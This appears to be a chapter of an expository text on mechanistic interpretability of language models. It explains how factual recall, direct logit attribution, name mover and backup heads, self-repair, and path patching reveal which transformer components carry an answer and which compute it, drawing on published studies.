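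Factual recall may also have several sources at once. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and described several independent mechanisms whose contributions to the correct attribute add up. It is therefore not surprising if patching the subject's last token has only a partial effect, even if the model does retrieve the fact there.

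### Trying to reverse-engineer the lookup

A team at Google DeepMind tried to explain how the MLPs perform the lookup, using the narrow task of recalling which sport an athlete plays. They studied Pythia 2.8B on 1,500 athletes, with baseball, basketball and American football as the possible answers.

Names make good test cases because people often share a first name or surname. Suppose Adam Smith and Will Jones play basketball, while Adam Jones and Will Smith play baseball. Neither part of the name alone predicts the sport, and as in the XOR problem, no linear readout of the two parts can recover it. Attention can copy the first name to the surname's position, but a nonlinear component such as an MLP has to combine the two.

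The team's account follows this division. Early attention combines the parts of the name, and several early MLPs turn the result into a representation from which a linear readout can recover the sport. A simplified version of the circuit, with five MLP layers taken from the model, recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

The team identified a stretch of the network that turns names into sports. They could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or to a single layer, and they regard their attempt to explain how it works as mostly a failure. Still, identifying the stretch is more useful for deciding between carrying and computing than a high score at one state, because it specifies both the input and the output of the process. But the result comes from one kind of fact with three possible answers, and it may not extend to facts that require several steps.

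### Redundant paths in newer models

Most of these experiments average over many facts or freeze many layers together. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) instead searched for the layers that each fact requires. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 layers and Qwen3 8B with 36.

Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". The search has three steps:

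1. Copy the states at the subject's tokens after one layer into all later layers, so that no further processing takes place there. Find the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German".
2. Feed the subject's embeddings directly into a higher layer. In the layers skipped, insert states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Choose the longest jump that keeps the answer "German".
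3. Repeat the jump from the output of the layer just reached, until no more processing is needed.

In the example, the first step stops at layer 9. A jump from the embeddings to layer 5 changes the answer to "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserves "German", and the next jump can go to layer 8. The result is a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be removed.

The first step shows that processing at the subject ends early. On average, the model needed no further changes there after layer 4.61 in Llama and layer 7.97 in Qwen, though some facts needed 15 layers or more. The answer may still not be present in the subject's states by then, because later heads and MLPs at other positions are still active and could retrieve it from a well-formed representation of Angela Merkel.

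Hochman and colleagues looked for such a representation by testing whether the model could reproduce the subject's full name from states along the path. It could do so for only 12.9% of paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. Retrieval apparently does not require any of these states to encode the name explicitly, but the test may miss an identity that the model stores in another form.

#### How distributed the paths are

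The average path had 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embeddings as one step. The great majority of facts needed more than one layer. Paths skipped at least one layer in 78.6% of Qwen's cases but only 33.1% of Llama's, so "non-contiguous" describes most paths in Qwen but not in Llama, where two thirds use every layer up to the point where they end.

Hochman and colleagues then continued the search past the early stopping point and found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

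A single mechanism can produce several paths. Suppose six layers each add one unit of evidence for "German", and the model gives that answer once it has four units. Any four of the six layers then form a minimal path, which makes 15 paths from one process of adding evidence. The search can split one process into many paths like this because it checks only whether the top answer is correct.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the alternative paths in an ordinary run. The layer where they end depends on what fills the skipped layers. When Hochman and colleagues used the subject's own most recent state instead of states for Bill Gates, the alternative paths ended around layer 18 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen. The average layer where the primary paths ended hardly changed, although the search sets an upper limit on that layer in advance. On the other hand, the search may miss many paths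 because it is greedy and does not try every combination.

#### Which earlier claims change

The results weaken the idea that a fact has one location. Restoring a state has the largest average effect at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, but a given fact may need several layers in sequence and may remain retrievable when some of them are bypassed. This fits the proposal by Meng and colleagues that middle layers accumulate information, but is harder to reconcile with a single layer normally retrieving a given fact by itself.

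Geva and colleagues describe a sequence in which the model enriches the subject and the last token then extracts the answer. This account also needs adjusting. When Hochman and colleagues kept only the final state of the path and replaced all earlier subject states with those for another person, Llama failed on 44.50% of facts and Qwen on 56.05%. In a separate test, at least one layer along the path had to pass information to later tokens in 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's. Later tokens therefore often begin taking information from the subject before its processing is complete. Some of the failures may have another cause, since the inserted states add information about the wrong person as well as removing information about the right one.

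The work of Hochman and colleagues does not change the evidence for MLPs. They skip or keep whole layers, each containing both attention and an MLP, so their method cannot show which of the two is needed to recall a fact. They also tested different models from those in the original severing experiments.

Their conclusion that knowledge is stored across many layers goes further than the path experiments support. They list three things a necessary layer might do: extract part of the attribute from its weights, prepare the subject's state for a later extraction, or convert an extracted value into a form the model can use. Only the first requires the layer to store any of the fact. A layer that only re-encodes the name would also appear on every minimal path if later layers could not use the name without it.

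## Direct effects on the output and heads that copy an answer

Some component has to write the answer at the last token, whatever the model retrieves at the subject's tokens. Direct logit attribution is a common way to find that component. It splits the logit difference into one contribution for each head and MLP, and needs only a single ordinary run. The components it finds may be copying an answer that earlier components computed.

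### Splitting the logit difference

Write the final state at the last position as $h = \sum_i c_i$, the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of the heads and MLPs there. Before the unembedding, the model divides this vector by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the vector's length. Some models also subtract the mean of its entries first. Only the division by $S$ is nonlinear, so we can fold the other steps into the unembedding. Let $u_r$ and $u_w$ be the resulting vectors for the right and the wrong answer. Apart from a constant, the logit difference is

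$$LD = \frac{h \cdot (u_r - u_w)}{S} = \sum_i \frac{c_i \cdot (u_r - u_w)}{S}$$

Each term of the sum is one component's contribution. It is large if the component's output points strongly along the direction that separates the two answers.

This split is exact for the run in question, but $S$ depends on all the components together. To isolate the effect of changing one of them, we have to hold $S$ at its original value. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, derive the direct effect of a layer in this way. For the logit difference, replacing $c_i$ with $c_i'$ and keeping everything else the same has the direct effect

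$$\frac{(c_i' - c_i) \cdot (u_r - u_w)}{S}$$

If the replacement contributes nothing, the direct effect is the component's original contribution with its sign reversed.

Suppose three components have projections of 6, 3 and −1 on the answer direction, and $S$ is 2. They contribute 3, 1.5 and −0.5, so the logit difference is 4. Removing the first component has a direct effect of −3, which leaves 1. In an actual run, removing it would also shorten the final state. If $S$ fell to 1.6, the other two components would contribute (3 − 1) / 1.6 = 1.25. The logit difference would then fall by 2.75 instead of 3, although neither component's output had changed.

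A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect, because its output can reach the last position only through an attention head. Early layers tend to have small direct effects even at the last position. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of early layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model, the total effects were large but the direct effects were close to zero.

### The last writer in the XOR network

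In the XOR network, the MLP computes $V$ and head R copies it to position 3, where the logit difference is $2V - 1$. R contributes the $2V$ term, and the −1 is a constant. With the same clean and corrupted inputs as before, the gap in logit difference between the two runs is 2. The table compares each component's patching effect with its direct effect, both as shares of that gap.

| Component | What it does | Patching effect | Direct effect |
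|---|---|---|---|
| M | carries $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| MLP | computes $V$ | 1 | 0 |
| R | carries $V$ | 1 | 1 |

Unlike the patching effect, the direct effect separates the MLP from R, but the component it picks out is the carrier.

A component with a high direct effect may compute the answer rather than only copy it. Suppose we change the network so that two heads copy $a$ and $b$ to position 3, and the MLP computes $V$ there and writes it along the answer direction. The MLP now has the whole direct effect. Now suppose the MLP instead writes $V$ along a direction that the unembedding ignores, and a second MLP copies it into the answer direction. The whole direct effect moves to the second MLP, although the first still computes $V$. Direct logit attribution finds the last component to write the answer, whether or not that component computed it.

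The same limit holds for Geva and colleagues' experiment applying the unembedding to attention outputs in factual recall. When the result matches the final answer, it shows that an attention block wrote the answer, but not where the model first retrieved it.

### Heads that copy names in GPT-2 small

Indirect object identification is the best-known case in which most of the last heads to write to the output carry the answer rather than compute it. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes such sentences. Across 100,000 of them, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was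 3.56.

To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They kept the other heads from responding to the change, but their "direct" effect includes routes through later MLPs. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Replacing any one of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, counting from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call these three name mover heads.

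Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated this search in *MURANO*, a software framework for interpretability experiments. The same three heads had the strongest effects, with head 9.9 the strongest of all. As in the original study, later MLPs could carry part of the effect.

A direct effect alone would not show that these heads copy anything. Wang and colleagues gave three further pieces of evidence:

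- From the last token, the name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59.
- The more attention a name receives, the more strongly the head writes in the direction of that name's logit. The correlation is above 0.81.
- The heads' weights turn a name into a prediction of the same name.

The last finding comes from a measure called the copy score. Wang and colleagues took the state at each name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix, and applied the final normalisation and the unembedding. This simulates the head attending only to that name. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

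Bayat Makou and colleagues obtained similar results. Average attention to the right name was 0.812, 0.742 and 0.460 for the three heads, and the tested names were among the top five tokens in 96% to 100% of cases. They caution that such measurements show what a head tends to do, but do not prove that it copied the answer in the original run. One reason is that the copy score uses states from the start of the network, whereas the name movers read states from much later layers. But the attention weights, the correlation and the direct effects all agree, so copying is by far the most likely explanation.

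The heads' inputs therefore already contained the name in usable form, at the position where it occurs in the sentence. A name mover is a carrier of the name with a high direct effect.

### Content and choice

A name mover does more than copy, because it has to copy "Mary" and leave "John". Two separate sets of weights control these jobs. The value and output weights, combined in $W_{OV}$, determine what the head moves. The query and key weights, combined in $W_{QK}$, determine how much attention $\alpha_j$ each position $j$ receives. With normalisation and a constant factor left out, the attention from the last position is

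$$\alpha_j = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(h_{\text{end}} W_{QK} h_j^{\top}\right)$$

If we fix these attention weights, the head's output is a linear function of the states it reads, so this part of the head can only carry information. The head must do any computing through its attention weights.

Suppose a head copies names perfectly with strength $k$, so that a name with attention $\alpha$ gains $k\alpha$ in its logit. The head contributes $k(\alpha_{\text{right}} - \alpha_{\text{repeated}})$ to the logit difference, where $\alpha_{\text{repeated}}$ is the total attention to both occurrences of the repeated name. With $k = 4$ and attention weights of 0.6 and 0.1, the contribution is +2. If the weights swap, it is −2, even though the names and the copying are the same, because the difference depends on which name gets more attention.

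Patching a head's whole output replaces content and choice together. The results below are for patching them separately in an idealised head that gives all its attention to the right name. The base is the Mary and John sentence, and the donor is "When Tom and Alice went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The right name comes first in the base and second in the donor.

| Taken from the donor run | Position copied from | Name the head writes |
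|---|---|---|
| Nothing | first name | Mary |
| Whole output | second name | Alice |
| Content only | first name | Tom |
| Attention weights only | second name | John |

Evidence from GPT-2 small fits this division. Which name the name movers copy depends on a signal from four heads in layers 7 and 8. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with their outputs on sentences that repeat the other name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The logit difference changed from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers copied "John" instead of "Mary".

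Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether this signal affects the choice or the content. They changed the earlier heads' input to each name mover's queries and, separately, to its values. Changing the input to the values had no measurable effect. Changing the input to the queries lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the clean-corrupted gap for head 9.9 and by 22.8% for head 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for head 9.6. In their replication, the original account of how the choice is made therefore holds for two of the three heads.

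#### Does the choice count as computing?

A name mover resembles the head that fetches the letter of a multiple-choice option. A linear readout given only the two candidate names and a signal for the correct name's position cannot recover the chosen name, so by this comparison the head computes the choice rather than carrying it.

However, the strict definition gives the readout all of the head's inputs, and these include the second occurrence of the repeated name. Let each name be a vector with a single 1 in its own place. In a sentence with a fixed layout, the right name is then the first name plus the second name minus the third:

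$$\text{Mary} + \text{John} - \text{John} = \text{Mary}$$

A linear readout can therefore recover the answer before the name movers act, so by the strict definition they carry even the chosen name. The same readout may fail when sentences have different layouts, because the third name is no longer at a known position. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, so how we classify the name movers would depend on whether we test the templates one at a time or together.

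Describing what each part of the head does is more informative here than labeling the whole head "carrying" or "computing". The head carries the name, and its attention weights determine which name, based on a signal from earlier heads.

### Heads that write against the answer

Wang and colleagues also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, with large negative effects. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of $W_{OV}$ reversed, their copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and suggest that these heads make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same two heads.

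These heads are also carriers, because a linear readout can use a negative signal as easily as a positive one.

The negative heads' behaviour depends on what the name movers have already written. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from sentences with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

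Negative heads make it hard to judge whether an explanation is complete. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an explanation that includes half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may seem to explain all of the model's performance. If four helpful heads contribute 1 each and two harmful ones contribute −1 each, the logit difference is 2, and any two of the helpful heads add up to that total.

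### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages over sentences with unrelated names. An average output still indicates that some name should follow, but not which one. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although removing these heads should reduce it much more if they write the answer.

Two later studies also removed the three heads from GPT-2 small, using their own prompts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat larger drop. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who again used average outputs, found no drop.

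| Study | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | about 3.56 | not given as a separate figure | −5% |
| Gong and colleagues | 2.57 | 2.29 | −11% |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | 3.484 | 3.520 | +1% |

Judged by removal alone, the three heads with the strongest direct effects would seem to be nearly irrelevant.

The explanation is self-repair. Wang and colleagues measured the direct effects again after the removal and found that other heads now wrote the right name. They selected eight and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mostly attended to the repeated name. After the removal, the negative heads wrote less strongly against the right name, and head 10.7 began to write in favor of it.

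Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads together contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 once the name movers were removed. To test whether this rise helped preserve the answer, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which happens to equal the backups' original contribution. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 rise, so other components probably made up for part of the loss.

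Self-repair may also explain why, in an experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues on the same task, the name-copying head that ranked first under denoising ranked only twelfth under noising. Restoring such a head in a corrupted run supplies the missing name, but if the head is corrupted in a clean run, backup heads can supply the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to an OR gate for this reason.

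#### Finding backups

A backup can have almost no effect until another head fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head by its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head with the name movers present and again without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows.

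The resulting ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time. The best score based on the intact model did so 66.5% of the time, and chance is 50%. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the figure averaged 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on the amount of damage.

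Ablating the name mover heads reveals other heads that write the answer. A rise in a backup head's direct effect after this ablation does not show that the head computes the name, and most of the known backup heads copy it.

### How far direct and total effects diverge

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right answer's logit and the change in the removed head's direct contribution:

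$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Without self-repair, and if no later component used the head's output, the logit would fall by the full 0.5.

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects on 1,209 factual prompts in a model from the Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

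They call the underlying behaviour the Hydra effect. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the model's top prediction, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, they explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Backup behaviour therefore does not require dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as a possible cause.

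The figure of 70% is an average for whole layers and does not apply to single heads. Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several families of models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from head to head and from token to token. Sometimes the response was larger than the head's original contribution, so the right answer's logit rose after the removal. For some heads, including one with a substantial direct effect, the direct effect did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit.

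No standard correction therefore turns a removal score into a direct effect. For the name movers, direct effects are a better guide to how "Mary" normally reaches the output, because a removal score also includes the backups' response.

The gap may also be smaller for components earlier in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that heads that copy the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to undergo self-repair. If so, removal makes the last components that write to the output look less important relative to the components that supply their input.

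### Where the repair comes from

Part of the repair comes from rescaling the final state and needs no later head or MLP. In the example with three components, removing the first one shortened the final state, so the remaining contributions were divided by a smaller scale and rose from 1 to 1.25. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling can make up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as a rough indication because it comes from tokens where the head had a high direct effect and depends on capping extreme values.

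Another part comes from components that normally offset the removed one. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, even though the component's direct contribution was $x$. The negative name movers behave this way, as do the late MLPs studied by McGrath and colleagues. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the effect in MLPs to small groups of neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt.

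Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second mechanism explains self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in one or two important neurons. A value of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured the contribution $E$ of units in later layers and fitted a straight line:

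$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A straight line suggests that a unit's response is always active, because a backup that switches on only when the main signal fails would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. In indirect object identification, seven of the ten testable heads followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

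This is good evidence that much of what looks like a reaction to damage is a steady response to the size of a signal, but it does not show that every backup opposed the answer beforehand. A head with $E = 0.3 - 0.2\lambda$ has a negative slope, yet it contributes +0.1 in the normal run and +0.3 when the signal is neutral. The backups that Gong and colleagues measured already contributed 0.57 together, so on balance they supported the right name. The proportion of negative slopes may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

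In their experiments, rescaling also accounts for at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Some of the difference may come from the interventions, since removing a head usually shortens the final state, while reversing a signal does not necessarily do so.

Results from Pythia-410M suggest that backups and opposing heads respond to different things. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from the text) one after another increased the backups' response and reduced the copy-suppressing heads' opposition almost to zero. A second intervention removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppressing heads again opposed the answer less, but the backups hardly responded, so the backups' response to full removal must depend on something besides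 that direct input.

For the name movers, Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to copy a name in response to a signal, and that the earliest ones may normally complete the task and signal that no more copying is needed. Two findings support this idea. On ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any intervention. In indirect object identification, they also begin to copy names if they receive the state that the name movers read, before the layers in between have changed it. This second result shows that the name movers and their backups can respond to the same signal, but not which of the intervening components normally stops the backups from copying.

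## Path patching between components

The name movers copy "Mary" because earlier heads send them a signal about which name to choose. To find the source of this signal, we need to trace information from one component to another. Ordinary activation patching can't isolate that route, because changing a component's output can affect every later component. Path patching changes only what the component sends to one chosen receiver.

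### The procedure

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of GPT-2 small. It takes an original prompt, a new prompt, a sender and a receiver. The sender is an attention head, and the receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final residual state. For example, to test whether head 7.9 influences where name mover 9.9 attends, we take the queries of head 9.9 as the receiver:

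1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give head 7.9 its output from the new prompt. Freeze every other head at its output from the original prompt, and let the MLPs and normalisation steps respond to the change.
3. Record the query that head 9.9 would form in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded query inserted into head 9.9. Let everything after that point respond as usual.
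5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched run.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks any route from head 7.9 to head 9.9 through a third head, such as one in layer 8. Step 4 starts again from the original prompt, so the new output of head 7.9 can affect the answer only through that one query. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

#### Testing a set of paths

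Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. One of their examples is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and residual connections:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each occurrence its own label lets us change them separately:

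$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, we supply a new input for $x_3$ and keep the original input for the other three. If $f_1$ ignores $f_0$, the output stays the same.

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of important paths. The experimenter feeds the new input to all the other paths and measures how much the output changes on average. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the average change when every path receives the new input. The patched output corresponds to Pearl's path-specific effect for the supposedly unimportant paths.

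A high score does not show what happens along the important paths. In the XOR network, head M brings $a$ to an MLP that computes $V$ from $a$ and $b$, and head R copies $V$ to the answer position. Both paths from the input pass through the MLP and then R. A hypothesis that lists these two paths explains everything, but it would do so whether the MLP or R computed $V$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localisation as finding which parts matter, leaving aside what they compute. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares language models trained on different languages, likewise notes that path patching by itself only identifies important heads.

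### What carriers and computing components predict

Path patching is more informative when we ask which variable each path brings to a component. A carrier such as R receives an already computed variable along one path, so blocking that path removes R's effect. A computing component such as the MLP receives different variables along several paths, and none of these variables is the result it computes.

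Blocking paths one at a time does not distinguish these cases, because the MLP's output is also wrong if either of its inputs is wrong. Pairs of inputs that give the same MLP output are more useful. With (1, 0) as the original input and (0, 1) as the new one, replacing what R receives from the MLP has no effect, but replacing only $a$ or only $b$ at the MLP changes its output.

A component that only adds its inputs could produce a similar pattern, although a linear readout can do the same addition. To check whether the component does more than add, we can replace the two inputs separately and together, and measure the component's own output each time.

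| Inputs taken from (0, 1) | Output if the component computes XOR | Output if it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ only | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For the adder, the separate changes are −1 and +1, which add up to the joint change of 0. For XOR, the separate changes are both −1, but the joint change is 0, not −2. This mismatch shows that the component combines its inputs nonlinearly. In a real transformer, small mismatches can also come from the normalisation step before a component, so only a clear mismatch is good evidence of computing.

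Heimersheim and Nanda apply path patching to their toy "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit. Restoring only two paths, from "Nobel" to the copying head and from "Peace" to the neuron, brings back "Prize". The answer also stays intact when they corrupt every path except those two and the one from the head to the neuron. The neuron thus receives "Nobel" by one route and "Peace" by another, but does not receive "Prize" by either, as we would expect of a component that computes the answer.

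These tests do not help with a component that computes from a single variable, such as an MLP that retrieves the city for a landmark. For such a component, we still have to compare what is readable before and after it.

#### An example with induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. In a text that begins "Nathan and Mary went to the store" and later contains "N", it helps the model predict "athan". In the simplest account, the head's three inputs bring different things:

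- The query brings the current token, "N".
- The key at "athan" records that the token before it was "N". A previous-token head, which copies each token to the position after it, supplies this information.
- The value brings "athan" itself.

The answer already reaches the head through the value path, so the head carries the answer's content. None of the paths specifies which position to copy from, so the head has to compute the match through its attention weights.

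Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account on a small two-layer model without MLPs. On their scale, 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do not matter. Allowing only the simplest paths explained 28.2% of the behaviour. When they also let first-layer heads process the token at the same position, the claim about values alone scored 86.2%, compared with 72.6% for queries alone and 55.8% for keys alone.

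The full account reached 73.5% by adding paths from several recent tokens and allowing for a second behaviour, in which one of the heads copies tokens that tend to repeat in any context. The simple account is therefore incomplete, mainly in explaining how the head selects a position.

### Mediation and amplification

Suppose a signal $s$ is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the logit difference is $3s$ plus a constant. Two arrangements of components A and B can produce this. In mediation, A sends $s$ only to B, which writes $3s$ to the output. In amplification, A writes $s$ directly to the output, and B reads the same signal and adds $2s$. The table shows the effect of restoring clean values in the corrupted run.

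| What is restored | Mediation | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Output of A, by all routes | 1 | 1 |
| Output of B | 1 | 2/3 |
| Only what A sends to B | 1 | 2/3 |
| Only what A sends directly to the output | 0 | 1/3 |

Patching whole components and recording only whether each patch has an effect cannot distinguish these arrangements, because A and B matter in both. B's score of 2/3 would not distinguish them either, because B could be a mediator while a third component passes on the rest of A's signal. Telling them apart requires measuring the effect of the direct path from A to the output.

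B can also oppose the signal, as the negative name movers do. If it cancels 70% of what A writes, restoring A's direct path alone moves the logit difference by more than three times the clean-corrupted gap.

A mediator does not have to compute anything. In the first example, B only multiplies $s$ by a constant (3 in mediation, 2 in amplification), so it is a carrier in both arrangements.

### Tracing the choice of name back to its source

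In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name mover heads write "Mary" at the last token. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from these heads. They focused on the queries because the values seemed to contain only the names, and because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task.

Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a clear effect through the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched these paths at the same time, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They call the four heads S-inhibition heads because they steer attention away from the subject of the second clause. From the last token, these heads mostly attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

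#### A name and a position

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by choosing different donor sentences:

- Replacing both names with random ones, in the same places, keeps the position signal but makes the name signal irrelevant.
- Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause keeps the name signal but reverses the position signal.
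- Making "Mary" the subject of the second clause reverses both.

They combined these changes to make six sets of sentences and patched in the four heads' outputs from each set. They patched whole outputs rather than single paths because the name movers, their backups and the negative heads depend on one another. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
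|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The logit difference is approximately $2.31p + 0.99n$, where $p$ is the position signal and $n$ is the name signal. Each is +1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $n$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name.

The position signal seems to be relative. Lengthening the beginning of the donor sentences while keeping the same distance between the two occurrences of "John" left the logit difference almost unchanged at 3.57.

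#### The heads that supply the position

Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that affect the values of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John" and found four, in two groups. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", using information that previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 placed there.

To find out what these four heads send, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal. The logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, it dropped less than 8% as much. The second test works like a same-value pair for position, and its result shows that these heads send mainly the position, not the name.

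The name signal must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely from the state at the second "John", which the S-inhibition heads read directly.

#### Where the model detects the repetition

The previous-token heads carry the name "John" to the next token, and the S-inhibition heads carry the position signal from the second "John" to the end of the sentence. Some component must first compute that signal, because no linear readout of the names can recover it.

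To see why, suppose a readout adds a weight for each name in each position, and should give 1 if the repeated name came second in the first clause and 0 if it came first. It should give 1 for "Mary, John, John" and 0 for "Mary, John, Mary". Only the third name differs, so the weight for "John" in the third position must exceed the weight for "Mary" there by 1. But the readout should also give 1 for "John, Mary, Mary" and 0 for "John, Mary, John", which requires the weight for "Mary" in the third position to exceed the weight for "John" by 1, so no set of weights works for all four sequences.

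The duplicate-token and induction heads are the best candidates for this computation. The clearest case is head 0.1, a duplicate-token head in the first layer, which can read only token and position embeddings. Its query and keys encode the names, and its value can encode the position of the earlier one. If its output encodes where "John" occurred before, the head must have computed the match itself. Head 3.0, the other duplicate-token head, is in a later layer and might use a match that an earlier head found.

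The induction heads may make a second comparison, between the current name and the name that a previous-token head has carried forward. They could in principle depend on the duplicate-token heads, but Wang and colleagues found no head with a significant effect on the induction heads' queries at the second "John".

The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. On random token sequences, the duplicate-token heads attend strongly to earlier copies of the current token. But Wang and colleagues did not check whether the heads' weights compare tokens and copy position information, and they did not study how the induction heads produce a position signal. They also patched the four heads together, so the 88% result does not show what head 0.1 sends by itself.

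The model's errors also suggest that it relies on detecting repetition. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. With an extra "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time.

Three other heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues suggest that these three heads amplify the position signal. The heads could do this by increasing attention to the second "John", which would make the S-inhibition heads copy more of the signal without changing its content.

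#### The query patches in a replication

In their replication, Bayat Makou and colleagues patched each name mover's queries separately. This had the expected effect for heads 9.9 and 10.0 but slightly raised the logit difference for head 9.6. Wang and colleagues could not have seen such an exception because they patched the queries of all the name movers together.

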